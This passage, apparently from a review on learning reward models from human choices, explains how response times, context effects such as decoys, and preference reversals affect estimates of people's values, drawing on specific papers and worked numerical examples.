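The last column shows about 25 seconds of deliberation in every row. Close comparisons give more information per answer but take longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Response times add nothing in the first row and very little for moderately close pairs. If people split 60/40, *v* is about 0.2, and using response times would reduce the number of answers needed by less than 3%. The benefit therefore depends on how many comparisons are lopsided.

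Li and colleagues tested the method on a task where a system has limited time to question someone and must then recommend the best option. The system asks questions in rounds and drops the options with the lowest estimated values after each round. They first checked the estimates alone on artificial problems with 10 options and 50 questions. As they scaled up all the values, the choice-only method first improved because the best option stood out more, then got worse because the choices became too predictable. Asking mainly about close pairs helped, but they had to tell the system in advance which pairs were close. The method with response times did best, especially for strong preferences.

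Li and colleagues then based simulations on three experiments with people. In one, 42 participants chose between gambles over pairs of foods. In another, 31 participants compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack ten times. In the third, 39 participants chose between two snacks. Li and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to each participant and used it to generate new choices and response times, repeating each simulation 300 times. In all three, adding response times reduced the chance of recommending the wrong option. These simulations had more realistic drifts and boundaries than the artificial problems, but they still assumed that participants follow the diffusion model exactly, which may not be true.

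### One answer per question

The ratio of averages is easy to calculate when someone answers the same question many times. But in a typical dataset for training a reward model, each pair of options has only one answer. A developer could train a second model to predict the average time for each pair, but any error in its predictions would distort the estimated rewards.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a training objective that mostly removes this problem. With a boundary of 1, it minimizes the average of

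$$\big(Y - (T - \hat t\,)\,\hat r_0 - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

*Y* is the choice, recorded as +1 or −1, and *T* is the decision time. *t̂* is the predicted average time, *r̂*₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, such as one from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and *r* is the final estimate. By the identity above, *r* times the average decision time should equal the average choice. The middle term corrects for answers that took more or less time than predicted.

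Suppose the true difference is 2 and the true mean time is 0.482, but the predicted time is 10% too high. Without the middle term, the estimated difference would be 1.82. Including the term, with a first estimate of 1.8 (10% too low), gives a final estimate of 1.98. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two earlier errors, so two errors of 10% leave one of about 1%. Statisticians call an objective with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

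For rewards that are linear in the features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, but only polynomially when the estimate also uses response times. In the last two rows of the table, going from *v* = 3 to *v* = 5 multiplies the number of answers needed by 54 for choices alone, but by less than 2 with times. Their guarantee also holds for pairs drawn at random and depends on an average over all of them. Li and colleagues' guarantee depends on the shortest mean decision time, so a single very easy question can weaken it.

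All the experiments used simulated choices and response times. In the most realistic one, Sawarni and colleagues took images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about half a million examples of people's preferences between AI-generated images. They replaced the people's choices with a simulated diffusion process for each pair, treating the scores of an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true values. The robust objective recovered the scores more accurately than the alternatives and led to better choices between new images.

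Another experiment used random neural networks as the true reward functions and 2,000 training pairs. It shows how much a more accurate reward function helps when a system only has to pick the better of two options:

| Boundary | Squared error: choices only | Squared error: times, simple objective | Squared error: times, robust objective | Value lost: choices only | Value lost: times, simple objective | Value lost: times, robust objective |
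|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.10 | 10.30 | 9.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 18.41 | 12.30 | 9.75 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2.5 | 20.19 | 13.15 | 10.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

At a boundary of 2.5, the robust objective halves the squared error but reduces the value lost through wrong picks by only 18%. The simple objective, which leaves out the correction, reduces that loss by almost as much.

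### Averages over different people

The examples so far have involved one person or people with identical values. Reward-model datasets usually pool choices from many anonymous people, and the pooled choices can favor the answer that is worse on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A by 0.5, the other 20% prefer answer B by 3, and everyone has a boundary of 1. B is better by 0.2 on average, but 58.5% of the choices are for A, so a Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by 0.17. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.17 would choose A equally often, so no number of further choices could distinguish it from the mixed population.

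The identity from the previous sections doesn't help here either, because a ratio of averages isn't the average of the ratios. The mean choice divided by the mean time is 0.21 in favor of A. But the response times contain the missing information. Most answers given within 0.36 seconds are for B, and most slower ones are for A.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a weighted vote recovers the average value difference exactly as the number of people grows, even if each person answers only once. Each vote gets a weight that depends on its response time. For a given boundary, only one smooth weighting works for every possible mix of people. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

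| Decision time (seconds) | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the example, the weighted votes average −0.2, which correctly puts B ahead. But the weights could make the method fragile. If A always appears first and 5% of people click on the first answer after 0.1 seconds without reading, their votes add 0.45 to the average and put A ahead. Randomizing the order would remove this bias, but the careless votes would still add a lot of noise.

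Calculating the weights requires knowing the boundary, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest answers. When the boundary is high, very fast answers are extremely rare, whatever people's values are, so they infer the boundary from how quickly answers become rarer as response times get shorter. This estimate converges slowly because it relies on a small part of the data.

Echenique and colleagues ran simulations with a true average of 0.25 and a boundary of 1.25. As the sample grew, the error of the weighted vote kept falling, but the error of the Bradley-Terry estimate stopped falling, even though they had given that method the true boundary. The results were similar when the options had four features and people's values for each feature followed any of four different distributions. They were only moderately worse when the boundary had to be estimated. Echenique and colleagues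 also analyzed real response times from recorded choices between sooner and later payments.

The goal is the utilitarian one of finding the option with the highest average value. Echenique and colleagues cite a lower bound on how far a method that uses only choices can fall short of this goal. With a boundary of 1, there are populations in which the best option has at least 1.31 times the average value of the option such a method would pick, even with unlimited data. With their estimator, the ratio approaches 1.

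Averaging values across people requires a common unit, which the model gets by assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise and the same boundary. Under that assumption, faster accumulation of evidence always means a stronger preference. Someone who cares deeply about an answer but finds the text confusing would accumulate evidence slowly, and so would count for less than someone with mild preferences and a very clear head. Response times can't settle whether this is the right way to compare people's values.

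### Adapting to a new person

Another way to handle disagreement is to learn each person's values separately. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few of their earlier ones. It doesn't need retraining for each new person.

They prove that a simple version of this network, with a single layer and linear attention, can fail when it is given only choices, even with unlimited examples. The network summarizes a person by averaging the differences between the options' features, with a plus or minus sign for each choice. This average is a nonlinear function of the person's values because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. The network can correct for this only with a fixed linear map learned from other people,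 so its predictions can be wrong for someone with unusual values. Dividing each average choice by the average response time makes the relationship linear, by the same identity that Li and colleagues use, and a linear map is then enough.

If one person follows the Bradley-Terry model and answers enough varied questions, an ordinary logistic regression recovers their values up to scale from choices alone. Sun and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't support their claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive networks. The failure in their theorem comes from the limits of the network, and a better network might learn to do what logistic regression does. Their proof that adaptation succeeds with response times also assumes that several people with identical values answer each question, so that the network can divide one average by another.

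In the simulations, Sun and colleagues tested both the simple network and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Some test subjects came from the same population as the training data, and others had values from a different distribution:

| Share of choices predicted correctly | Simple network | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar population, choices only | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Familiar population, choices and times | 87.8% | 90.5% |
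| New population, choices only | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| New population, choices and times | 89.1% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved predictions for new populations but worsened them for familiar ones. This may be because a choice-only network can use what it has learned about the population, while a ratio of noisy averages adds error.

Sun and colleagues also used the real choices and response times of the 42 participants in the food-gamble experiment, whom Li and colleagues had only simulated. They trained GPT-2 on most of the participants and held out a small group. With 16 example choices, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% on the held-out group and from 67.5% to 71.0% on participants seen in training. With four examples, the gains were under three percentage points. The results are encouraging because the data were not simulated from a diffusion model, but they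 come from a single small experiment on quick decisions about food.

### A test that doesn't need the diffusion model

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, ask what response times reveal about preferences when the noise in a person's values can follow any distribution. They use a random-utility model in which the true preference is the average difference in value between the options. They also assume that a person answers faster when the chosen option is further ahead in value at that moment.

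Under these assumptions, choosing an option more often doesn't prove that the person prefers it. Suppose someone favors tea by 1 on 60% of mornings and coffee by 3 on the other 40%. They usually choose tea, but on average they favor coffee by 0.6.

Response times allow a simple test of average preference. If the person chose tea more often than coffee within every time limit, they prefer tea on average. This works because a choice within a given limit means that the difference was at least a certain size. Tea's lead at every limit therefore means that differences of any given size or larger favor tea at least as often as coffee, so the average must favor tea too. In the example, the person answers faster on coffee mornings. Coffee leads at short limits and tea leads overall, so the test is inconclusive.

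In an earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) describe this condition as a weaker form of first-order stochastic dominance, a standard way of ranking distributions. They show that data from standard drift-diffusion models always satisfy it. In the simple model above, the distribution of decision times is the same whichever option the person picks, so the more popular option leads at every time limit.

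Under the stronger assumption that the variation is symmetric around its average, one can also use response times to infer preferences between options that the person never compared. For example, someone who picks coffee over water faster than they pick tea over water probably prefers coffee to tea. If the variation also has the same shape for every pair, which economists call Fechnerian noise, one can predict how often the person would choose coffee over tea.

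The basic test gives at most the direction of a preference. It would be inconclusive for the mixed population above, because B leads among the fast answers and A leads overall. The weighted vote gives an answer because the diffusion model specifies exactly how much stronger a preference must be to produce a faster choice.

### Other reasons to be slow

All the methods that estimate preference strength need the time a person spent deciding, but a computer records the total time, which includes reading the options and pressing a button. In the three experiments that Li and colleagues used, this extra time averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds. They found that leaving it in made almost no difference to the system's recommendations.

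With a boundary of 1 and an extra 0.64 seconds in every response, true differences of 1, 2 and 3 would be estimated as 0.54, 0.86 and 1.02. The order would still be right, which is enough to recommend the best option when each is compared with a fixed reference. But the strongest preference would appear less than twice as strong as the weakest, when it is actually three times as strong.

Sawarni and colleagues argue that their robust objective is barely sensitive to a small mistake in the assumed reading time. This doesn't seem to hold when the same mistake affects every recorded time. If all times are 0.1 seconds too long, a model trained on them will also predict times that are 0.1 seconds too long. The two errors cancel in the correction term, so the mistake goes uncorrected and a true difference of 2 is estimated as 1.66. The objective protects against errors in predicting the recorded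 times, but not against leftover reading time in the recorded times themselves.

Echenique and colleagues have a partial solution. A fixed delay would ruin their basic estimate of the boundary, because it makes very fast answers impossible, which looks like an infinitely high boundary. Their corrected version estimates the delay and the boundary together, but it requires the delay to be the same for everyone and every question. They leave varying delays to future work. When people compare answers from language models, reading times clearly vary, since one answer may be a sentence and the other a page. In the earlier example, the difference between a preference of 2 and one of 3 was only 0.15 seconds, which even small errors in estimating reading time could hide.

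Caution can vary as well. Li and colleagues' regression assumes that a person has the same boundary for every question. Someone who doubles their boundary for medical questions out of caution would seem to have preferences half as strong there. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate of the boundary settles on the lowest one when people have different boundaries. Suppose a few people have a boundary of 1 and everyone else has a boundary of 2. A cautious person's vote after two seconds should have a weight of 0.50, but the method would give it 0.004, so cautious people would effectively lose their votes. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate boundaries for groups that a developer can observe, such as people using different tasks or interfaces, and point out that small differences within a group do little harm.

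The simple diffusion model may also be wrong to imply that a person's mistakes take exactly as long as their correct choices. Li and colleagues note that psychologists capture differences between these times with more complicated versions, in which the drift and the starting point vary between decisions. If a simulation leaves out these differences, measuring how much they matter requires real response times, such as those in the food-gamble test or in the data behind *ResponseRank* (2025), another method that uses response times to learn preference strength.

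Even if the model is exactly right, the drift reflects the value difference as the person perceives it, which may be far from the deliberative reward. Response times may therefore fail to separate Xing's two similar poems from the medical answers with the hidden dose. If the raters of the medical answers think for as long as the raters of the poems but never take in the dose, the drift is close to zero for both, and the choices and times are the same. Times would distinguish the two only if the inattentive raters decided too soon. For example, with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.05, a person chooses the better option 52.5% of the time and takes about a second. With a boundary of 0.05 and a drift of 1, the percentage is the same, but the decisions are 400 times faster.

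## Laboratory experiments on how the options offered change choices

The response-time methods compare two options at a time and assume that each option's value doesn't depend on what else is offered. Since the 1970s, psychologists and marketing researchers have tested this assumption by adding a third option to a pair and checking whether people still choose between the first two in the same proportions. The proportions often change. Researchers call this a context effect, and they have studied three kinds in particular.

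### Two cars and three possible additions

Suppose that buyers are choosing between two cars. Car A costs $24,000 and travels 40 miles on a gallon of fuel. Car B costs $18,000 and travels 30. Half the buyers choose each car, and then the dealer adds a third:

| Third car | Price | Miles per gallon | Comparison with A and B | Name of the effect | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $27,000 | 35 | Worse than A in both respects, but worse than B only on price | Attraction | A gains buyers, although hardly anyone buys D |
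| C | $30,000 | 50 | Makes A the middle option | Compromise | A gains relative to B |
| S | $18,300 | 30.5 | Almost the same as B | Similarity | S takes more buyers from B than from A |

In the first row, D is the decoy, A is the target and B is the competitor.

The noisy-rational formula predicts that buyers who don't take the third car will still split evenly between A and B, so all three effects contradict it. The similarity effect is the duplicates problem with cars instead of paths, and it is compatible with regularity. The attraction effect violates regularity if A's share rises above 50%. The compromise effect may or may not violate it, because A also loses some buyers to C, so its share can fall even as its lead over B grows.

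### The founding experiments

Amos Tversky explained the similarity effect in 1972 with a process called elimination by aspects. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes it as a process in which a person picks an attribute, drops every option that falls short on it, and repeats this until one option is left. If half the buyers choosing among A, B and S start with fuel economy, they drop B and S and take A. The other half start with price, drop A, and split evenly between B and S. A then gets 50% of the choices and B and S get 25% each, while the noisy-rational formula gives each car about a third.

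Elimination by aspects still obeys regularity, and in 1977 Duncan Luce wrote that no experiment had disconfirmed that condition. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tried to disconfirm it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. Some choices included a decoy that was worse than the target on one or both attributes and better on neither, but still better than the competitor on one. Adding the decoy increased the target's share of choices, although the similarity effect should have reduced it, since the decoy usually resembled the target. In one comparison between groups, 44% of students chose a particular car over its competitor when there was no decoy, and 66% did when there was one.

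The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks after the first session, 93 of the students repeated the task without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without one. Students had picked the decoy only 2% of the time. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 63% favored the target when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

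They also suggested several reasons for it. Car D, for example, raises the highest price on offer from $24,000 to $27,000, which may make B's $6,000 advantage over A seem smaller. Or people may compare the cars in pairs and count wins, so adding a car that A always beats gives A an extra win.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option that is easiest to justify. A is easy to justify because it is plainly better than D. A middle option is also easy to justify, so Simonson predicted the compromise effect as well. In the experiments, products tended to gain share when they became the middle option. Both effects were stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. This could matter for paid raters, who often know that somebody will check their work.

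### How well the effects replicate

All three effects replicate when the options are short lists of numbers. Noguchi and Stewart asked 503 people online to choose among products such as mouthwash, light bulbs and exercise classes. Following a rule they had set in advance, they excluded 150 people who chose a plainly worse product on at least one of two control questions. The remaining 353 showed all three effects. The exclusions made sense for testing theories of choice, but a dataset of online judgments might well include people like the 30% they excluded.

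The attraction effect also appears when money is at stake. In *Attraction Effect in Risky Choice Can Be Explained by Subjective Distance* (2017), Mohr, Heekeren and Rieskamp offered 18 people gambles adjusted for each person so that the target and competitor were about equally attractive. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 5.7 percentage points on average. Adding a gamble that was worse than both the others made no significant difference, so the effect depends on the third option being worse than one of them but not the other.

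Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the attraction effect typically disappears when people can taste a drink, or when they see a hotel room's quality in a photograph and only the price is given as a number. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylized options. They think people can't easily make the necessary comparisons between qualities they perceive directly. A price of $27,000 is obviously worse than $24,000, but it may not be obvious that one hotel room looks slightly worse than another.

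Noguchi and Stewart cite studies in which the attraction and compromise effects were smaller for people who knew the type of product well, and others in which time pressure reduced all three effects. They also describe experiments in which adding an option between two extremes took buyers from only one of them, and in which the middle option was usually the least popular, which is the opposite of a compromise effect.

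People also differ in how the options offered affect their choices. Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, gave 40 people 225 choices each among three gambles while recording their eye movements. Each of the two main gambles served equally often as target and competitor, so without a context effect the target should have received half of the choices between them. Its average share of those choices was 56% with a decoy and 53% when it was the middle option, though the uncertainty range for the 53% included 50%. In the decoy trials, nine people chose the target more than 70% of the time, while 15 of the 40 showed no attraction effect or a reversed one. Some people avoided the middle option.

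In a meta-analysis that Noguchi and Stewart describe, people with a strong attraction effect also tended to have a strong compromise effect but a weak similarity effect. Molter and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attraction and compromise (r = 0.24, uncertainty range −0.05 to 0.51). The layout of the information may matter too. They cite an experiment in which presenting the options one by one produced the similarity effect, while presenting them attribute by attribute produced the other two. Correcting everyone's choices by the same amount would therefore make the estimates worse for some people and some layouts.

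Part of this variation may come from perception. Izakson, Zeevi and Levy (2020), in *Attraction to similar options*, showed people rows of dots and measured how easily they noticed groups among them. People who noticed smaller gaps also showed a stronger attraction effect, both in a first experiment with 38 people and in a preregistered replication with 81. Someone who readily groups nearby things may also be quicker to see A and D as a pair, and so to notice which is better.

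### How accumulation models produce the effects

Four process models extend evidence accumulation to choices among three or more options. Each can produce all three context effects, but for different reasons.

The first is multialternative decision field theory. At every moment the person attends to one attribute and notes how each option compares with the others on it. Preferences build up from these comparisons, and similar options inhibit each other. Mohr and colleagues give the update rule:

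$$P_t = S\,P_{t-1} + V_t$$

*P<sub>t</sub>* lists the preference for each option at step *t*. *V<sub>t</sub>* lists each option's momentary advantage over the average of the others, plus noise. The matrix *S* determines how much of the previous preferences survives and how strongly the options inhibit each other. For two options at a distance *d*, its entry is

$$S_{ij} = \delta_{ij} - \varphi_2\, e^{-\varphi_1 d^2}$$

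where δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 for an option paired with itself and 0 otherwise. The parameter φ<sub>2</sub> sets how fast preferences fade, and φ<sub>1</sub> sets how quickly inhibition declines with distance.

We can calculate a decoy's effect by giving each car one point for every $6,000 off the price and one for every extra 10 miles per gallon. If A scores 2 on price and 3 on economy, then B scores 3 and 2, and D scores 1.5 and 2.5. When the buyer thinks about price, A's advantage over the average of the other two is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, B's is 1.25 and D's is −1. When the buyer thinks about economy, A's advantage is 0.75, B's is −0.75 and D's is 0. If the buyer gives each attribute half their attention, the average advantages are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for D.

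Now suppose that 90% of each preference survives from one step to the next and that A and D inhibit each other with a strength of 0.05. B is different enough from both that its inhibition is close to zero. Leaving out the noise, the preferences at the second step are:

$$A:\; 0.9(0.25) - 0.05(-0.5) + 0.25 = 0.50$$

$$B:\; 0.9(0.25) + 0.25 = 0.475$$

D's preference is negative, so subtracting a fraction of it raises A's. As D falls further, the boost grows:

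| Step | Car A | Car B | Car D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | −1.39 |
| 10 | 2.34 | 1.63 | −3.68 |

Without D, the average advantages of A and B would both be zero and buyers would split evenly. The model also uses inhibition to explain the compromise effect. Car A is close to both B and C, so it inhibits both, and preferences for B and C tend to rise and fall together. B and C then compete for the same buyers, while the rest choose A. The similarity effect comes from shifting attention, much as in elimination by aspects. B and S both do well when the buyer is thinking about price, so they split the choices made at those times.

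The leaky competing accumulator also has preferences that fade and inhibit each other, but it explains the attraction effect by loss aversion, the tendency to give disadvantages more weight than advantages. In a simplified calculation, a car's score is the sum of its advantages over each of the others minus twice the sum of its disadvantages. With only A and B on offer, each scores 1 − 2 = −1. With D added, A has advantages of 2 and a disadvantage of 1, so it scores 0, while B has advantages of 2.5 and disadvantages of 1.5, so it scores −0.5. If disadvantages counted only once, A and B would still be tied, at 1. With C instead of D, A scores −2 and the other two score −3 each, which is a compromise effect.

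In the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for each option builds up at a steady rate during a choice, without attention jumping between attributes. The rate varies randomly from one choice to the next and depends on the option's advantages and disadvantages, with small differences counting for more than their size would suggest. A's small advantages over D therefore help it a lot. B and S each have a small disadvantage against the other, which hurts both and produces the similarity effect. The compromise effect comes partly from giving disadvantages extra weight and partly from a value function that favors balanced options.

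In the fourth model, Noguchi and Stewart's multialternative decision by sampling, people compare two options at a time on one attribute, and the better option gets one point, however large the difference. With only A and B, each wins one of two possible comparisons. When D is added, A wins three of its four, B wins two and D wins one. People also compare similar options more often, which gives A more chances to win against D.

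This extra attention to similar options explains the compromise effect. Among A, B and C, every car wins two of its four comparisons, but buyers consider A most often because it resembles both of the others. The similarity effect comes from the model's assumption that people tend to overlook small differences. A 10% difference counts as a win half the time, and a 20% difference almost always does. Buyers rarely notice the $300 difference between B and S, so those two cars rarely win comparisons against each other, while A beats both on economy.

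### Where the models disagree

Noguchi and Stewart fitted three of the models to the choices of their 353 participants. The estimated accuracy for new choices was too similar to separate them. This is an awkward result for anyone hoping to replace the noisy-rational formula, because the models disagree about what people are accumulating:

| Model | What builds up | When the person stops |
|---|---|---|
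| Multialternative decision field theory | Differences on the attribute with the person's attention | One option is far enough ahead |
| Leaky competing accumulator | Differences, combined over attributes | At a time set from outside |
| Multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator | Differences, combined over attributes | One option reaches a fixed total |
| Multialternative decision by sampling | Number of wins | One option is far enough ahead |

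If people only count how many comparisons each option wins, a choice contains little information about whether one car is slightly or vastly cheaper than another. The models also differ in some of their predictions. Critics of decision field theory have pointed out that a second decoy, even worse than D, should raise the preference for D and so make D inhibit A, which means that adding a terrible car would help B. Noguchi and Stewart found this improbable, but nobody had tested it when they wrote. Critics of the linear ballistic accumulator have shown that small changes in the attributes can reverse the attraction effect it predicts.

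Response times have mainly helped researchers work out what makes people stop deliberating and choose. Most decisions are fairly quick, with a long tail of slow ones, and in the last second or so people look more and more at the option they are about to choose. According to simulations that Noguchi and Stewart cite, both patterns occur together only if people stop when the evidence for one option is far enough ahead of the evidence for the others. If people stopped when the evidence for one option reached a fixed total, their last glance would go to the chosen option, but the earlier ones could go anywhere. This counts against the usual version of the linear ballistic accumulator, which uses a fixed total. However, the conclusion depends on eye movements as well as response times, and on the assumption that looking at an option adds evidence for it.

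Context effects shrink when people have to hurry. A model in which context changes the values at once, without accumulation, can't explain this. But Molter and colleagues found that slower participants didn't have stronger context effects, and that people weren't significantly more likely to choose the target in their own slower decoy trials. There was a small difference of 3.8 percentage points when the target was the middle option. Many fits of accumulation models don't use response times. Mohr and colleagues, for instance, let decision field theory run for 1,000 steps until the preferences settled.

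Eye movements suggest that a model may not need context-dependent values to produce moderate context effects. Molter and colleagues tested a model in which each gamble has a fixed value that counts for less while the person is looking elsewhere. It predicted 74.3% of choices correctly, compared with 57.9% for decision field theory, and it fitted 36 of the 40 people best. People looked slightly longer at the target than at the competitor, and the model used these differences to predict their choices. But it used gaze data that decision field theory didn't have, and it doesn't explain why the decoy changed where people looked. It also underestimated the strongest attraction effects. Molter and colleagues also searched through 192 combinations of mechanisms. A model that combined fixed values and gaze with inhibition between similar options best described nine people, most of whom showed strong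 attraction effects.

### What a decoy does to inferred values

Under the noisy-rational formula, adding an option shouldn't change the inferred difference in value between the other two. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, and then choose a newly added option 2% of the time, A should keep 68.6% of choices and B 29.4%.

Suppose instead that the new option is a decoy that resembles B, and that nobody chooses it but the split between A and B becomes 60/40. With β = 1, the difference a reward learner infers falls by about half, from 0.85 to 0.41. If half of the records came from each menu, the pooled split would be 65/35 and the estimate would be 0.62, so the estimate would depend on how often the dealer displayed the decoy.

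The ranking is still correct in this example, so a system that only had to pick the better car would pick the right one. A system that had to decide whether A was worth an extra cost of 0.6 units would accept the cost using the first estimate and reject it using the second. Larger effects can also change the ranking. For the car in the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the inferred difference would go from −0.24 without a decoy to 0.66 with one.

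Most effects are probably smaller than that. In Molter and colleagues' study, the average attraction effect corresponds to a difference of 0.24 in favor of the target gamble. They had adjusted the gambles to be about equally attractive, and context effects are most visible in such close choices. A shift of 0.24 would move a 50/50 split to 56/44 but a 95/5 split only to 96/4. Most of these experiments therefore provide little evidence about options that differ a lot in value.

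It is also unclear which estimate a developer should want. The 70/30 split also comes from a particular menu, one with two options, and these experiments don't show that it is the true measure of what people value. The 0.85 is probably closer to people's deliberative reward if the decoy distracts them, but the 0.41 may be closer if the decoy helps them notice something relevant about the options. Some accounts treat context effects as a computationally rational use of uncertain information, which would favor the second possibility.

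### Feedback with two options and with more

Most comparisons used to train reward models have only two options, which avoids the most direct form of the problem because no third option can act as a decoy. The options also tend to be texts or images rather than pairs of numbers. If Frederick and colleagues are right, raters would often fail to notice that one essay is slightly worse than another in every respect, so the attraction effect would be weak even with three essays.

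Some developers show raters more than two responses to the same prompt, ask for a ranking, and split it into pairs for the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and the model treats each pair as if the rater had not seen the other two responses. The problem is more serious in records of product choices, because shops and websites display many similar products with prices and ratings beside them. These conditions are close to those in which the laboratory effects are strongest, although shoppers who know the products well should be less susceptible. If the records list every product on display, a learner can check for the problem by testing whether the odds between two products change with the other products shown. This test is impossible if the records contain only the chosen product and one rejected product.

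Some developers now use AI judges to compare several outputs at once, and these judges' choices can also depend on which options are offered. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI judges on sets of three images, adding a fourth that the judges had rated as worse. They tried up to fifty such images per set, one at a time. In 34% to 46% of the sets, the judge's pick depended on which worse image they added, compared with 9% to 18% when they added near-identical copies of a single worse image. A single added image changed the pick only about as often as a grey square did, so it isn't clear that this is the attraction effect seen in humans. Asking the judges about two images at a time, in both orders, almost eliminated the problem.

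When people choose between two options, other options they remember seeing earlier can still influence them. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which people chose between two computers, one with more memory and a higher price. People were less willing to pay for the extra memory if it had been cheap in an earlier pair, and more willing if it had been expensive. In another experiment, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between those two amounts, the more likely the shopper was to choose the £1.50 gamble. Earlier pairs could similarly affect a rater who judges hundreds of pairs in a day.

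Choices between pairs can also form cycles when the options are incompletely described. Suppose one car is listed with a price of $24,000 and a warranty rating of 70, a second with a price of $16,000 and 24 miles per gallon, and a third with 32 miles per gallon and a warranty rating of 50. Each pair shares only one attribute, so the second car beats the first on price, the third beats the second on fuel economy, and the first beats the third on warranty. Noguchi and Stewart report that people do choose in such cycles when they see two options at a time, but are roughly indifferent when they see all three together. Here, a single set of scores can represent the choices people make from the larger menu but not those they make from pairs.

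## Laboratory experiments on how the question changes the answer

People can rank the same options differently when only the question changes, for example from "Which would you take?" to "How much is each one worth?" Psychologists call this a preference reversal. It differs from a context effect, which comes from changing the options. Preference reversals matter for reward learning because some developers ask people to compare two answers and others ask for a score, and both treat the result as a measure of the same values.

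### A likely win and a long shot

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic set out to produce reversals in 1971. Earlier experiments had shown that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while their prices depended mostly on the amounts. People might therefore choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the second. The experiments confirmed this, and Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with bets like these:

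| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Each gambler chose between a likely win and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports that they chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot, as did 87% of those who had chosen the likely win. Random errors would produce reversals more evenly in both directions, but if half the gamblers chose each bet, only about 11% of those who chose the long shot put a higher price on the likely win.

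A person who sticks to such answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they prefer the likely win to the long shot, but price the likely win at 10 chips and the long shot at 26. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 26 chips, trade them the likely win for it, and then buy the likely win back for 10. The person has lost 16 chips, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

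Economists were skeptical, and in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to eliminate the effect. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the earlier experiments. They added special incentives, let people say they were indifferent and controlled for the order of the questions, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of participants, with similar results. Reversals disappeared in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent.

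### Overpricing or circular choices

A reversal could mean that people's choices go in circles, or that their prices don't match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sure payment. Suppose someone chooses the likely win over the long shot but prices the likely win at $4 and the long shot at $7. The experimenters then ask them to choose between each bet and $5 in cash:

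| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the likely win? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | The choices form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | The price of the long shot was too high |
| Long shot | Likely win | The price of the likely win was too low |
| $5 | Likely win | Both prices were wrong |

Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. Nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot, and about a quarter involved underpricing the likely win. "Overpricing" here means that the price was too high to match the person's choices, which may themselves have been wrong.

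Tversky and his coauthors attributed the overpricing to compatibility. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts in the bet. Slovic describes a test in which some of the prizes were movie passes or restaurant dinners instead of cash. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, so compatibility seems to explain a good part of the effect but not all.

Delayed payments produce reversals too. People chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but priced the later payment higher 75% of the time. The explanation is less certain here. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) found about as many reversals, even after allowing for imprecise answers, but also found substantial numbers of cycles in the choices themselves. If that is right, no single set of values would reproduce even the choices alone.

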